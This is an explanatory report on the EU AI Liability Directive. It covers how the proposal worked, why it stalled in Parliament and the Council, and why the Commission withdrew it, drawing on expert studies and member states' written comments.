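# The EU AI Liability Directive: how it stalled and why the Commission withdrew it

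## What the directive proposed and how an EU proposal becomes law or is withdrawn

The AI Liability Directive (AILD) was a proposed European Union law on compensation for damage that artificial intelligence causes. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, put it forward on 28 September 2022. It would have made lawsuits in national courts easier to win when the claimant has to show that somebody was at fault. Work on it stalled in the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the governments of the member states), which both had to agree for it to become law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October.

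The Commission meant the AILD to work alongside two other laws that the EU adopted in 2024. The AI Act sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems. The revised Product Liability Directive (PLD) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful (strict liability). The AILD was for the remaining claims, which depend on someone's negligence or intent. Because it was a directive, each member state would have had to write it into national law before it took effect there, whereas a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly.

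The AI Act works through checks, monitoring and penalties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a version of the AILD text updated to match the final AI Act, states that such rules provide no compensation to an injured person. Instead, the Act gives individuals a right to an explanation and a right to complain to the authorities that supervise the market, as Cristina Frattone wrote in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

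### Why harm from AI is hard to prove

Suppose an employer uses a recruitment system that scores job applications and sends rejections without human review. A woman who is rejected suspects that the system marked her down because the vendor trained it on records of past hires, nearly all of them men.

Under ordinary fault-based law, she has to prove that the vendor or the employer breached a duty, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. Because the software's output comes between the breach and the damage, proving causation means showing both that the skewed training data led to her low score and that the low score led to her loss. The European Commission saw the first of these as the main difficulty, because AI systems can be so opaque, complex and autonomous that a victim may find it close to impossible to connect a particular human mistake to a particular output.

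She has only a rejection email, while two companies hold the training data, the logs and the scoring rules. The AI Act requires the vendor to document much of this, because recruitment is one of its high-risk categories, but gives her no right to see the documents. National courts have also differed on how much companies must reveal. Verfassungsblog contrasts a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which protected a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret, with a 2020 ruling by a court in The Hague, which found that an automated system for targeting welfare-fraud investigations violated human rights law.

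The Commission based its legal case for acting on the EU's internal market. It cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. It also pointed to national AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal that mentioned plans to clarify liability, and warned of 27 diverging regimes. Its proposal was modest in scope, leaving definitions of fault, types of damage and the amount of compensation to national law and letting member states keep rules more generous to claimants. The Commission considered strict liability with compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, but put that off to a review five years after the deadline for member states to implement the directive, a choice disputed in later studies.

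### Article 3: getting the evidence

Article 3 would have let national courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system that may have caused damage. The applicant would first have had to ask the vendor or the employer for the evidence. If they refused, she could have gone to court before suing anyone, as long as she presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. For example, she might have shown that she was rejected two minutes after applying, although she met every listed requirement, while men with weaker records got interviews.

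The judge could then have ordered the vendor to hand over, for example, the parts of the training records that bear on whether the data met the AI Act's quality standards. The order would have had to be necessary and proportionate. The judge would also have had to consider the protection of trade secrets, and could have limited who saw them. If the claimant had already sued the employer and the vendor held the records, she would first have had to make all proportionate attempts to get them from the employer.

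If a defendant failed to obey a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. A vendor that withheld its training records, for example, would have been presumed to have used inadequate data unless it showed otherwise. The presumption would have applied only to a defendant in a claim for damages. It would not have applied to a company that ignored the applicant's own letter, or to a vendor that defied a court order in a case against the employer alone.

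The usefulness of the disclosure provision would have depended on how judges interpreted "plausible", which the proposal does not define. Verfassungsblog reports the criticism that the plausibility requirement could overwhelm claimants and so undermine the whole provision. The criticism is fair, since people who need disclosure usually have little evidence to start with, and a strict judge could have rejected their requests at the outset.

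### Article 4: the presumption of causality

Disclosure might show that the vendor's data were bad. It would not show that the bad data produced this applicant's score. For that gap Article 4 offered a presumption of causality, meaning that the court would assume the link between the fault and the output unless the defendant disproved it. To get the presumption, the applicant had to satisfy these conditions:

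1. **Fault.** She had to prove a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred, or have the court presume one under Article 3. Against the vendor of a high-risk system, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted: poor training data, lack of transparency, no effective human oversight, inadequate accuracy or security, or failure to correct a known problem. Against the employer, it was enough to show that it had ignored the instructions for use, failed to monitor the system, or fed it irrelevant or unrepresentative data. A failure to file paperwork with a regulator would not have sufficed.
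2. **A likely influence.** It had to be reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output. Training data with hardly any women in it and a low score for a qualified woman would probably have met this test.
3. **Damage from the output.** She had to prove that the rejection gave rise to her loss.

The third condition might have been the hardest for her to meet. If 300 people applied for one post, the court could presume that skewed data lowered her score, but she could still fail to show that a fair score would have got her the job. Whether a lost chance counts as damage would still have depended on national law.

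Even when all the conditions were met, the court could not apply the presumption to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The European Commission hoped this exception would encourage companies to keep and share good records. A defendant could also rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. For instance, the vendor might rerun her application through a version of the system trained on balanced data and get the same low score.

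If the tool had fallen outside the AI Act's high-risk categories, Article 3 would not have applied, and she could have relied on the presumption only if the court considered it "excessively difficult" for her to prove the link. Judges were to consider how autonomous and opaque the system was, and she would not have had to explain how it worked. But the text sets no threshold for this difficulty, and Verfassungsblog argues that such vague wording put at risk the uniformity the directive was meant to create. If the defendant was a private individual using AI outside work, the presumption would have applied only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

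The European Commission stressed that none of this reversed the burden of proof, which is largely correct. The claimant would still have had to prove fault and damage. The directive would have presumed only the causal link between the fault and the AI system's output, which was the hardest link for the claimant to see.

Recital 15, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, also set out a large exception. The directive did not need to cover cases where the AI system only gave information or advice and a human then made the assessment that caused the damage. The Commission reasoned that a claimant in such a case can trace the harm to a person's act, so proving causation is no harder than usual. If a recruiter had read the applicant's score and then rejected her, she probably could not have relied on either article.

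Verfassungsblog criticises this exception because people often rely heavily on a machine's recommendation without examining it. Frattone suggests that courts could have narrowed the exception by drawing on *Schufa Holding*, an EU Court of Justice case on credit scoring, and ruling that a decision substantially shaped by an AI system was not a human assessment. No court had the chance to try this. An employer would surely have argued the opposite, for example that a recruiter who approved a ranked list in bulk had still made a human assessment.

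### Why the Product Liability Directive does not help her

The PLD does not require the claimant to prove fault, so at first sight it looks like a better route. It treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Its disclosure rules and presumptions resemble those of the AILD and are not confined to high-risk AI.

The obstacle is the kind of damage. Article 6 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) allows compensation only to natural persons, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes, but excludes property only if its use is exclusively professional. The recitals in *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) add that pure economic loss, privacy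 infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. The applicant has lost a salary, perhaps because of her sex. Unless the rejection also made her ill, she has no claim under the PLD. She keeps her fault-based claim under national law, but she would still be starting from the rejection email, with the evidence held by the two companies.

The PLD is also only now taking effect. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December to update their laws to comply, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps,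 and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no progress that the law firm knew of.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November that would apply only from 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

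### How the EU makes a law

For most EU laws, including the AILD, only the Commission can make the proposal. Parliament and the Council then have to adopt the same text. Each first works out its own position. In Parliament, a committee drafts it under a lead member, the rapporteur. In the Council, a working party of national officials goes through the text before ministers take it up. Negotiators from both sides then usually meet with the Commission in talks called trilogues. If the Council accepts Parliament's position at this first reading, the law passes; otherwise a second and a third reading can follow.

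The treaties set no deadline for the first reading, so a proposal that too few governments or members of Parliament want can sit without action instead of being voted down, as the AILD did for a time while the institutions waited for the AI Act.

### The power to withdraw

Article 293(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows the Commission to alter its proposal at any time "as long as the Council has not acted", but it does not mention withdrawal. In the leading case, *Council v Commission* (2015, C-409/13), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that this article and the Commission's right to propose laws together give the Commission a power to withdraw a proposal.

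The dispute was about loans and grants to financially troubled countries outside the EU. In 2011 the Commission proposed a general framework under which it could approve this aid itself, to avoid the delays of passing a separate law each time. Parliament and the Council agreed that they wanted to keep passing separate laws. The Commission offered a compromise, warned them in February and April 2013 that it might withdraw the proposal, and did so on 8 May, allegedly the day they were about to finalise their deal. The Council sued with the support of ten member states, and lost.

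The Court of Justice nonetheless limited this power. The Commission can withdraw a proposal only until the Council has acted. A briefing from Parliament's Members' Research Service (2015) places the cut-off at the Council's approval of Parliament's first-reading position, a stage the AILD never reached. The Commission also may not use withdrawal as a veto over the legislators. It must give Parliament and the Council its grounds, and if they challenge the decision, it must support those grounds with "cogent evidence or arguments". The court can review the decision and annul it. In the case before it, the court found that the Commission was justified because the planned amendment would have defeated the purpose of the proposal. The Commission had also met its duty of sincere cooperation by trying to reconcile the positions and giving warning.

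In practice the duty to give reasons is light. The Commission's letter of 8 May 2013 named the treaty article but gave no other reasons, and the judges accepted this because Commission officials had explained the reasons in earlier meetings. Peers (2015) concluded that, procedurally, a withdrawal seemed "very easy to justify". *The Commission's power to withdraw legislative proposals and its parliamentarisation* notes that the institutions later added provisions on withdrawal to their Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making, a pact on how they work together.

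The Court of Justice's judgment did not settle whether deadlock is a sufficient ground for withdrawing a proposal, which matters for the AILD. The 2013 withdrawal stopped two legislators who had agreed, whereas in 2025 the Commission said it foresaw no agreement. Although the Council had argued for a narrow power of withdrawal, it accepted that the Commission may withdraw a proposal when a long lack of progress "presages failure". It would have struggled to argue otherwise ten years later. Parliament had made no such concession, but would still have had to show that agreement was within reach. Verfassungsblog expected the court to uphold a withdrawal of the AILD unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately. The treaty allows only two months to bring a challenge. According to the European Law Blog's *Curtailing the Commission’s right to withdraw* (2015), the time for contesting another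 withdrawal, that of a package of laws on the circular economy, had already run out by May 2015.

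## What the expert studies concluded: repair, replace or drop the directive

Most of the expert evidence on the AILD comes from three studies. Commission staff wrote the *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) to support the proposal. Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) requested a second opinion, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) published *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, by the German law professor Philipp Hacker, on 19 September 2024. JURI also requested *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025) by Andrea Bertolini, a professor of private law. Bertolini finished it in July 2025, five months after the Commission announced the withdrawal, so his arguments are relevant to the quality of the AILD but cannot have caused its withdrawal.

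| Study | Question | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | How can people harmed by AI get the same protection as people harmed by other technology? | Scores for three options, using consultations, commissioned studies and estimates | Ease the burden of proof now, reconsider strict liability later |
| Hacker | Did the Commission look at the right options, and is the AILD still needed beside the PLD? | Review of the Commission's assessment and legal analysis of the text | Keep the AILD, widen it and make it a software liability regulation |
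| Bertolini | Should the EU drop, keep or rewrite the AILD? | Comparison of four options by their effect on national law, efficiency and innovation | Rewrite it as strict liability for high-risk systems |

### Why the Commission put off strict liability

The European Commission compared three options. The first was to ease the burden of proof through the disclosure rules and presumptions that became Articles 3 and 4. The second was to do this and add strict liability for businesses operating AI that endangers the public, such as in drones or autonomous vehicles, possibly with compulsory insurance. The third was to ease the burden of proof first and review the need for strict liability later.

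Commission staff scored each option from −5 to +5 on six criteria. The option with immediate strict liability got 21 points. The other two tied at 24 because both would have put the same rules into force at first. The Commission treated the choice between them as political and chose the one with a review, partly because Parliament had asked for some strict liability in 2020.

Immediate strict liability lost its three points on legal certainty, coherence and proportionality. The Commission thought it was too early to define which products strict liability should cover. Insurers had little accident data, and the lighter rules might turn out to be enough. In a public consultation, 59 of the 84 businesses that answered the question opposed minimum EU rules on strict liability, although almost all the individual small firms that replied were in favour. The Commission also had no court cases to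 learn from, because most of the systems it was worried about had not reached the market.

Governments' views were also unclear. Authorities from only five member states answered the consultation, and they disagreed. A follow-up workshop produced neither clear support nor clear opposition, which the Commission attributed to a "wait-and-see" attitude.

The Commission's main economic estimate was that the directive would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. Staff calculated this by estimating that uncertain and diverging liability rules would affect €10.2 billion to €21.3 billion of that market in 2025, then taking 5% of the affected amount. The 5% relied on a study by the consultancy Deloitte of packages that combined an easier burden of proof with strict liability. Deloitte had not estimated the effect of the easier burden of proof alone. The Commission admitted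 this, but argued that most of the benefit came from clearer and more uniform rules, which the directive would provide with or without strict liability. That is plausible, but it is an odd reason to choose the option without strict liability.

The Commission's cost estimates are shaky, but they don't show that strict liability would have been expensive, so they add little to the case for postponing it. The chosen option would have raised liability insurance premiums across the EU by €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year. Strict liability would have raised them by €8.89 million to €26.82 million, or by €12.44 million to €37.57 million if insurance were also compulsory. Europeans paid about €42 billion for general liability insurance in 2019, so even the highest estimate is less than 0.1% of the total. The Commission also expected strict liability to make lawsuits slightly cheaper for defendants,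 because nobody would need to pay experts to argue about fault. Its reasons for postponing strict liability were mostly about timing and political feasibility.

### What Hacker thought the Commission had missed

Hacker criticised the Commission for exploring too few options and for cutting short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially those of strict liability. The law firm Linklaters lists the missing options in *Tackling AI liability*: a regulation, strict liability with a cap on damages, broader presumptions of negligence, and a full reversal of the burden of proof that the defendant could still rebut.

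Most of this criticism is fair. For instance, the Commission had compared a directive only with a non-binding recommendation. But it had considered reversing the burden of proof, which Parliament proposed in 2020, and rejected this before the scoring stage. It argued that a reversal would treat victims of AI better than victims of other technologies, and noted that 54 of 86 businesses were opposed.

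JURI also needed to know whether the AILD still had a purpose now that the PLD covered software, and Hacker concluded that it did. According to a summary by the law firm Noerr, *AI Liability Directive* (2024), he reasoned that the PLD does not adequately cover discrimination, violations of personality or intellectual property rights, or purely financial loss. The rejected job applicant, who has lost only a salary, is the kind of claimant he had in mind.

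### More systems, more software, more kinds of harm

The AILD borrowed its risk categories from the AI Act. Hacker thought this was a mistake because, as MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* explains his argument, the Act's categories reflect risks to society, while liability law deals with damage to a particular person. He proposed a broader category of "high-impact" systems, to which the disclosure rules and the stronger presumptions would apply. It would include:

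- all the high-risk systems in the AI Act;
- general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT;
- autonomous vehicles and other transport systems, which the AI Act leaves largely to separate safety laws;
- insurance other than life and health insurance, which the Act already covers.

Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, who then loses a client. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so this person could not have used Article 3 to get evidence from the developer under the Commission's text, but could have under Hacker's version. If the developer had failed to evaluate its model or reduce systemic risks as the AI Act requires, a court could have presumed that this failure caused the harmful output.

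MediaLaws objects that a duty to "mitigate possible systemic risks" is vague, and that developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. It recommends a clear code of practice, which existed only as a first draft at the time. Without one, developers could hardly know in advance whether they had met the duty.

The directive's Article 3 applied only to high-risk systems, so someone harmed by a system the AI Act bans would have had a weaker right to evidence than someone harmed by a legal high-risk one. Hacker recommended either strict liability for banned systems or presumptions of fault and causality that the defendant could not rebut. This is probably his easiest recommendation to defend, since a company has no good claim to protection when it should not have been running the system.

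He also wanted to make evidence easier to get. According to Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, instead of meeting the plausibility requirement, claimants would only have to show that they suffered harm and that an AI system was involved, and perhaps that a link between the two was not implausible. The defendant's competitors would not get this easier test, because they might sue to obtain trade secrets. MediaLaws points out that a claimant who is not a competitor today may become one later, so courts would also have to restrict how people used the information.

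Hacker's most ambitious proposal on scope was to cover all software. He argued that ordinary software can be just as hard for a victim to investigate, and that the legal definition of AI is too vague to decide who gets help. The PLD already covers all software. McCann FitzGerald's *The Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* describes his further argument that stricter rules for the harms in the PLD would make sense if those harms were more serious than the ones left to the AILD, which he did not think they were. If legislators insisted on limiting the law to AI, he wanted official guidelines with examples of what counts as AI.

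The European Commission had seen no need to extend the rules to conventional software. It said that programs following rules written by a programmer do not put victims in a fundamentally harder position, and that nobody had identified a general problem with applying national liability law to digital technology. Hacker has the better argument about the boundary, because a claimant should not have to spend money proving that a scoring tool is AI before getting to the dispute itself. But the rules would be hard to extend, because the presumptions for high-risk systems depend on breaches of the AI Act, and ordinary software has no equivalent list of duties. Hacker suggested borrowing the "excessively difficult" test that the AILD set for AI outside the high-risk categories. MediaLaws notes that courts were supposed to judge difficulty by features such as autonomy and opacity, and it is unclear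 what they would look for in a conventional program.

The additional harms on Hacker's list were discrimination, violations of personality and other fundamental rights, damage to professional property, pure economic loss, and environmental damage from the energy and water that AI consumes. Except for the environmental damage, this was a smaller change than it looks, because the AILD left the types of damage to national law and could already have helped with a discrimination claim in any country that allows one. Hacker wanted the text to say so explicitly. The European Commission had refused to harmonise the types of damage because doing so would have let people claim for some losses only if AI had caused them.

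### Harm that should never happen and harm that is part of the job

Strict liability is much harder to apply to a recruitment system than to an autonomous car that hits a pedestrian. If 300 people apply for one post, even a perfectly fair system must reject 299 of them, and an employer who had to compensate everyone the system disadvantaged would stop using it.

Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, distinguished two kinds of AI system. "Illegitimate-harm models", such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI, should not hurt anyone when they work properly. "Legitimate-harm models", such as credit scoring systems, unavoidably disadvantage some people because their purpose is to rank or reject people. He proposed strict liability for high-risk systems of the first kind. For credit scoring and similar uses, courts would presume a defect or fault and a causal link, and the company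 could rebut both presumptions.

The distinction is useful, and it explains why a single liability rule for every high-risk system is likely to work badly. But some systems are hard to classify. One that ranks patients for a scarce treatment is medical AI, but it also has to put somebody last. The "legitimate" label also applies to the type of system, not to each decision it makes. If a recruitment system rejects an applicant because of her sex, the harm is clearly not legitimate, but she would still have to rely on presumptions.

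Sources disagree about how firmly Hacker recommended strict liability to Parliament. McCann FitzGerald lists it among his recommendations, and the Agence Europe headline *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* attributes the idea to Parliament itself. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports only that he called for a more detailed assessment of it. Covington's account fits better with the official abstract, which says the study discusses a mixed framework. Hacker saw good reasons on both sides. Strict liability would simplify compensation and make companies bear the costs of their systems, but it could also discourage small companies, encourage abusive lawsuits and keep useful AI off the market. MediaLaws complains that he offers no way to balance these interests. That seems a little harsh, since the distinction between the two kinds of harm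 is an attempt to do so.

Much of Hacker's EPRS study repeats his 2023 paper, in which he called the Commission's two liability proposals "half-hearted" and recommended a single regulation instead. JURI therefore knew roughly what to expect. The overlap doesn't weaken the arguments, but the paper and the study should count as one expert's opinion. Hacker changed his mind on one point. In 2023 he wanted to apply high-risk rules to general-purpose models only when somebody used them for a high-risk purpose, but in 2024 he put all general-purpose AI in the high-impact category. In between, the EU had added duties for these models to the AI Act, which a liability law could then refer to.

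### From a directive to a software liability regulation

Hacker's last major recommendation was to replace the directive with a regulation, so that an AI developer selling across Europe would not have to study 27 national versions. He also recommended joint liability rules so that companies along the supply chain would share the cost. According to LexBlog, the options included presuming equal shares and banning contracts that stop a company from recovering money from its suppliers.

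Hacker's ideas were hard to adopt because liability law is old, differs a great deal between countries and matters to national lawyers. The European Commission had chosen minimum rules because it expected governments to fight full harmonisation. Linklaters called some of his ideas "extremely far-reaching and controversial", and singled out strict liability and the regulation. Weeks after he published the study, the EU adopted the revised PLD as a directive, which, as LexBlog observed, made a separate regulation on AI liability less likely.

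The study gave the AILD's supporters a good answer to the claim that the PLD was enough. But it also made their job harder, because a government that already disliked a modest directive on evidence was unlikely to prefer a regulation that covered all software.

### Why Bertolini ranked the original directive last

Bertolini considered four options: withdraw the AILD, keep it unchanged, rewrite it around a specific fault-based rule for high-risk systems, or turn it into a strict liability regime for those systems. He ranked strict liability first, the new fault-based rule second, withdrawal third and the unchanged AILD last.

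His objection to withdrawal was that each country would make its own rules. Germany already had a law on automated driving, and Italy was considering an AI bill. But he expected national rules to diverge under the original AILD too, and thought the directive would also obstruct a better law. Claimants would have had to prove a lot to get a presumption covering only part of the causal chain, so he expected courts to return to national rules that they knew and that helped victims more. He also thought the AILD's idea of fault, a breach of specific AI duties, fitted badly with areas such as medical malpractice, where a court has to judge how a doctor behaved.

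That last step, which ranks the AILD below withdrawal, is debatable. The Commission had planned a review after five years, and the EU can replace a directive that does not work. It did so with the PLD, but only after 39 years, which supports Bertolini's case.

An example from the European Commission shows what he wanted instead. A cleaning robot fails to recognise a pushchair in front of a colourful advertisement and injures the baby. The cause might be a flaw in the robot's vision software, an update that nobody installed, an inattentive supervisor or sabotage. Under fault-based law the parents have to find out which, and even with the AILD they would have needed to prove somebody's fault or get a court to presume it.

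Under Bertolini's model, a person harmed by a cleaning company's high-risk robot would claim only from the company, as the operator that controls the robot and profits from it. The company or its insurer would pay, and could then try to recover the money from the software's maker. Companies would include the cost of insurance in their prices. Since nobody would have to prove fault, the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions would become largely unnecessary.

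This is much simpler for the parents than anything in the AILD, but it depends on there being one obvious operator. Bertolini also suggests that the law could refer to the AI Act's "provider" and "deployer" instead of a single operator. These are often different companies, so victims might again have to work out whom to sue, unless they could claim the full amount from either.

### Where the studies disagree, and how little evidence there is

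None of the three studies recommended withdrawal as the best choice or concluded that the Product Liability Directive (PLD) was enough. All three predicted that national rules would diverge if the EU did nothing. Defenders of the withdrawal can cite Bertolini, but only for the view that having no directive was better than adopting the proposed one.

Hacker wanted to extend the AILD to all software, while Bertolini thought its scope was already too broad and wanted to concentrate on high-risk AI. Bertolini's strict liability would also seem to cover the job applicant, since high-risk systems include those used in recruitment, whereas Hacker's distinction would leave her with presumptions. However, Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* says that Bertolini's proposal addresses "physical or virtual harm", which may not include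 a lost job.

The European Commission expected the threat of lawsuits to make companies more careful, but Bertolini found no evidence that product liability had increased investment in safety. He attributed such investment to safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputation. If he is right, the main purpose of a liability law is to pay victims quickly and cheaply, and strict liability does that better than rules about evidence.

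Decided cases would help to settle such questions, but there were hardly any. Reading the legislation is enough to see that Article 3 leaves out banned systems and that the PLD does not compensate a lost salary, but it doesn't show how often victims give up because they lack evidence, or how strictly judges would have interpreted "plausible". Bertolini's prediction that courts would ignore the AILD is an educated guess. He bases it on the old PLD, which produced few lawsuits and even fewer wins for claimants, but few lawsuits can also mean that insurers settled.

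The economic estimates are weaker still. Besides its figure of up to €1.1 billion, the European Commission cited earlier work for Parliament that put the benefits of EU liability rules at €54.8 billion by 2030, or €498.8 billion after counting effects such as fewer accidents. Those figures did not refer to any particular set of rules, and the Commission called the work inconclusive. The Commission also had its researchers model a concrete product, robot vacuum cleaners. They estimated a gain of €30 million to €54 million, but that estimate is of little use for judging the effects in hiring or medicine.

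Opponents of a stricter regime have the same problem with evidence, though some of their arguments do not depend on numbers. If a company is strictly liable for an AI system but not for a machine or an employee doing the same job, it has a reason to avoid AI even where AI is safer. Covering all software, as Hacker proposed, would treat AI and other programs alike, but companies would still have that reason to choose a machine or an employee instead. The European Commission also doubted that insurers could cover strict liability for every use of AI, which is an argument for limiting strict liability to a short list of dangerous uses.

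The think tank ECIPE made the broader economic objection in *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*. It warned that stricter liability for software would increase legal uncertainty and might lead companies to stop selling some products in Europe. The paper was about the revision of the PLD, which the EU adopted anyway. Those rules are only now taking effect, so there is no evidence yet of whether companies will withdraw products.

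## What the Council's and Parliament's records show: where the proposal stalled

Neither Parliament nor the Council adopted a position on the AILD in the three years before its formal withdrawal. In the Council, national officials held what Parliament's Members' Research Service calls "preliminary discussions". In Parliament, the internal market committee (IMCO) adopted an opinion asking for the proposal to be rejected, but JURI, the committee in charge, never voted on a text.

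In October 2024, governments were still arguing about whether to negotiate on the AILD at all. Some law firms have reported an earlier agreement. Covington & Burling's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive into a Software Liability Regulation* (2024), for example, states that Parliament and the Council informally agreed on the text in December 2023. The firm seems to have confused the AILD with either the AI Act or the PLD, since Parliament and the Council reached deals on both that month.

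### Parliament's request and the long wait

Parliament asked for an AI liability law two years before the Commission proposed one. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), wrote the first draft of the request. *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime* (Voss, 2020) included detailed recommendations for a regulation on liability for operating AI systems. Parliament adopted its resolution on 20 October 2020, calling for harmonised rules and strict liability for operators of high-risk AI.

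The Commission instead proposed a directive that made fault easier to prove, and Voss became rapporteur for a much weaker law than he had wanted. The resolution shows that Parliament once supported strict liability, but it does not count as a position on the AILD because it came before the proposal, and voters elected a new, more right-leaning Parliament in June 2024.

In February 2023 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) listed the next step as "Publication of draft report", and that was still the next step two years later. Only advisory bodies had finished their work. The European Economic and Social Committee adopted an opinion in January 2023, and the European Data Protection Supervisor did so in October that year.

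Parliament and the Council had suspended work on the AILD until they adopted the AI Act. This made sense, because the directive took its definitions and many of its duties from the Act, which they were still rewriting. But the delay weakened the case for the directive. By the time they returned to it, they had agreed on a PLD that covered software, and governments could reasonably ask what a second liability law would add.

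Voss also had doubts. In early July 2024, he was concerned about overlap with the PLD but expected to find enough "loopholes" to justify continuing, Paolo Sasdelli reports in *Proposed liability rules aim to shape AI responsibilities*, an article for the law firm Bird & Bird.

The European Commission sent out its updated text on 24 July 2024. Under the 2022 version, companies would already have faced a presumption if they failed to monitor an AI system. The update extended the presumption to companies that used unrepresentative input data, replaced "user" with the AI Act's term "deployer", and corrected the references to the Act. Sasdelli calls the changes significant, citing both grounds for the presumption, but this overstates them because only the second was new. The update did not add the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to the list of companies whose breaches of the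 AI Act could trigger the presumption, although the Act had since given them duties of their own.

### What fourteen governments wrote

Hungary chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2024. On 26 September it sent governments questions about Articles 3 and 4. It asked how victims could find out whom to sue, whether they should have to seek evidence from the defendant before a court turned to a third party, when courts could order the disclosure of trade secrets, and whether the presumption of causality needed changing.

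Fourteen of the 27 member states answered. On 17 October, the Council's secretariat circulated their comments on the European Commission proposal. These comments are the best evidence of what governments disliked about the proposal, but they are incomplete. Germany and Spain did not answer, and Hungary did not ask whether governments wanted a directive at all, so a state that only answered the questions may still have opposed it.

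| Member state | Position | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| France | Do not resume negotiations | French courts can already order evidence and presume causation; the text is too complex |
| Sweden | Supported the aim, but wanted the presumptions removed and saw no need for the disclosure rules | Swedish law already provides for disclosure, and its courts assess evidence freely |
| Finland | Could not support Article 3 as written | Strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit; found Article 4 very hard to understand |
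| Czechia | Doubted the need for the directive | No experience with such cases; the new rules could overshadow Czech strict liability rules that help victims more |
| Denmark | Cover only high-risk AI | A wider law would overlap with the PLD and push makers of other systems to adopt costly safeguards |
| Italy | Keep the presumption of causality, with conditions | Feared strict liability in disguise and poorly supported claims |
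| Austria | Divided | National stakeholders disagreed, but all found the text very complicated; it offered victims little relief |
| Belgium | Make it simpler and cover more cases | Too complicated for the small benefit to victims; AI rules inside the PLD would have worked better |
| Netherlands | Supported the goals, but not the text | Article 4 would make cases harder for Dutch claimants |
| Lithuania | Keep the presumption with fewer conditions (a provisional view) | Disclosure before a lawsuit would interfere with national procedure |
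| Latvia | Consider strict liability, especially for banned AI | Victims could find fault very difficult to prove |
| Poland | Make the rules easier for victims to use | Seeking evidence from the defendant first could be too hard; the test for AI outside the high-risk categories was vague |
| Croatia | Accept the presumption of causality | It resembles Croatia's own rule on dangerous things and activities |
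| Portugal | No comment on the presumption | Described its existing rules on evidence |

France was the only one of the fourteen to ask outright for the talks to stay closed. It also said that, at a working party meeting on 17 May 2024, a majority of member states had expressed major reservations about continuing. France had an interest in describing the meeting this way, and Sweden mentioned only "several" other states with objections. Still, in both accounts, serious opposition arose well before the Commission's 2025 work programme, and in France's it also came before the updated text and Hacker's study.

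Croatia was the only state to accept the presumption of causality without asking for changes. Almost every other state that discussed Article 4 complained that it was complicated or unclear, but they disagreed about what to do. France and Sweden thought their own law was good enough, while Belgium, the Netherlands, Latvia and Poland worried that the directive would do too little for victims. A compromise that satisfied those four was likely to displease France and Sweden.

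The Dutch government explained its worry with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software might have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering might have failed after the software recognised it. To use the presumption, the claimant would first have to prove that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the accident, which an ordinary person can't find out. The Netherlands therefore wanted the presumption to cover the whole link between the defendant's fault and the damage.

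Belgium found a similar problem with the duty to monitor. A company normally monitors a system after it has produced an output, so it could easily show that better monitoring would not have changed that output and defeat the presumption the claimant was relying on. Belgium also wanted to remove the exception for cases where a human makes the final decision, and quoted Hacker's warning that companies could have people "rubberstamp" a machine's recommendations.

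France and Austria noticed that Articles 3 and 4 could work against each other. Austria asked whether a company that obeyed a disclosure order would automatically avoid the presumption, since the claimant would then have access to evidence. France gave the example of a claimant who gets an inconclusive expert report. She might lose the presumption because she had access to an expert, and then lose the case because the expert couldn't prove causation. This is a good objection to the drafting, but deleting a paragraph would have fixed it.

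The claim that national law was already good enough is less convincing for the EU as a whole. France, Sweden and the Netherlands described ways to get evidence before suing. Belgium said it had no such procedure, Lithuania allowed only the safeguarding of evidence at risk, and Czechia allowed disclosure before a lawsuit only in competition cases. Finland said a victim who sued the wrong company first could not recover the cost, even after winning against the right one. The governments' answers therefore support the Commission's point that victims' chances depended on where they lived. They also show why governments resisted, because a common rule on evidence would have changed court procedure in many countries for just one technology.

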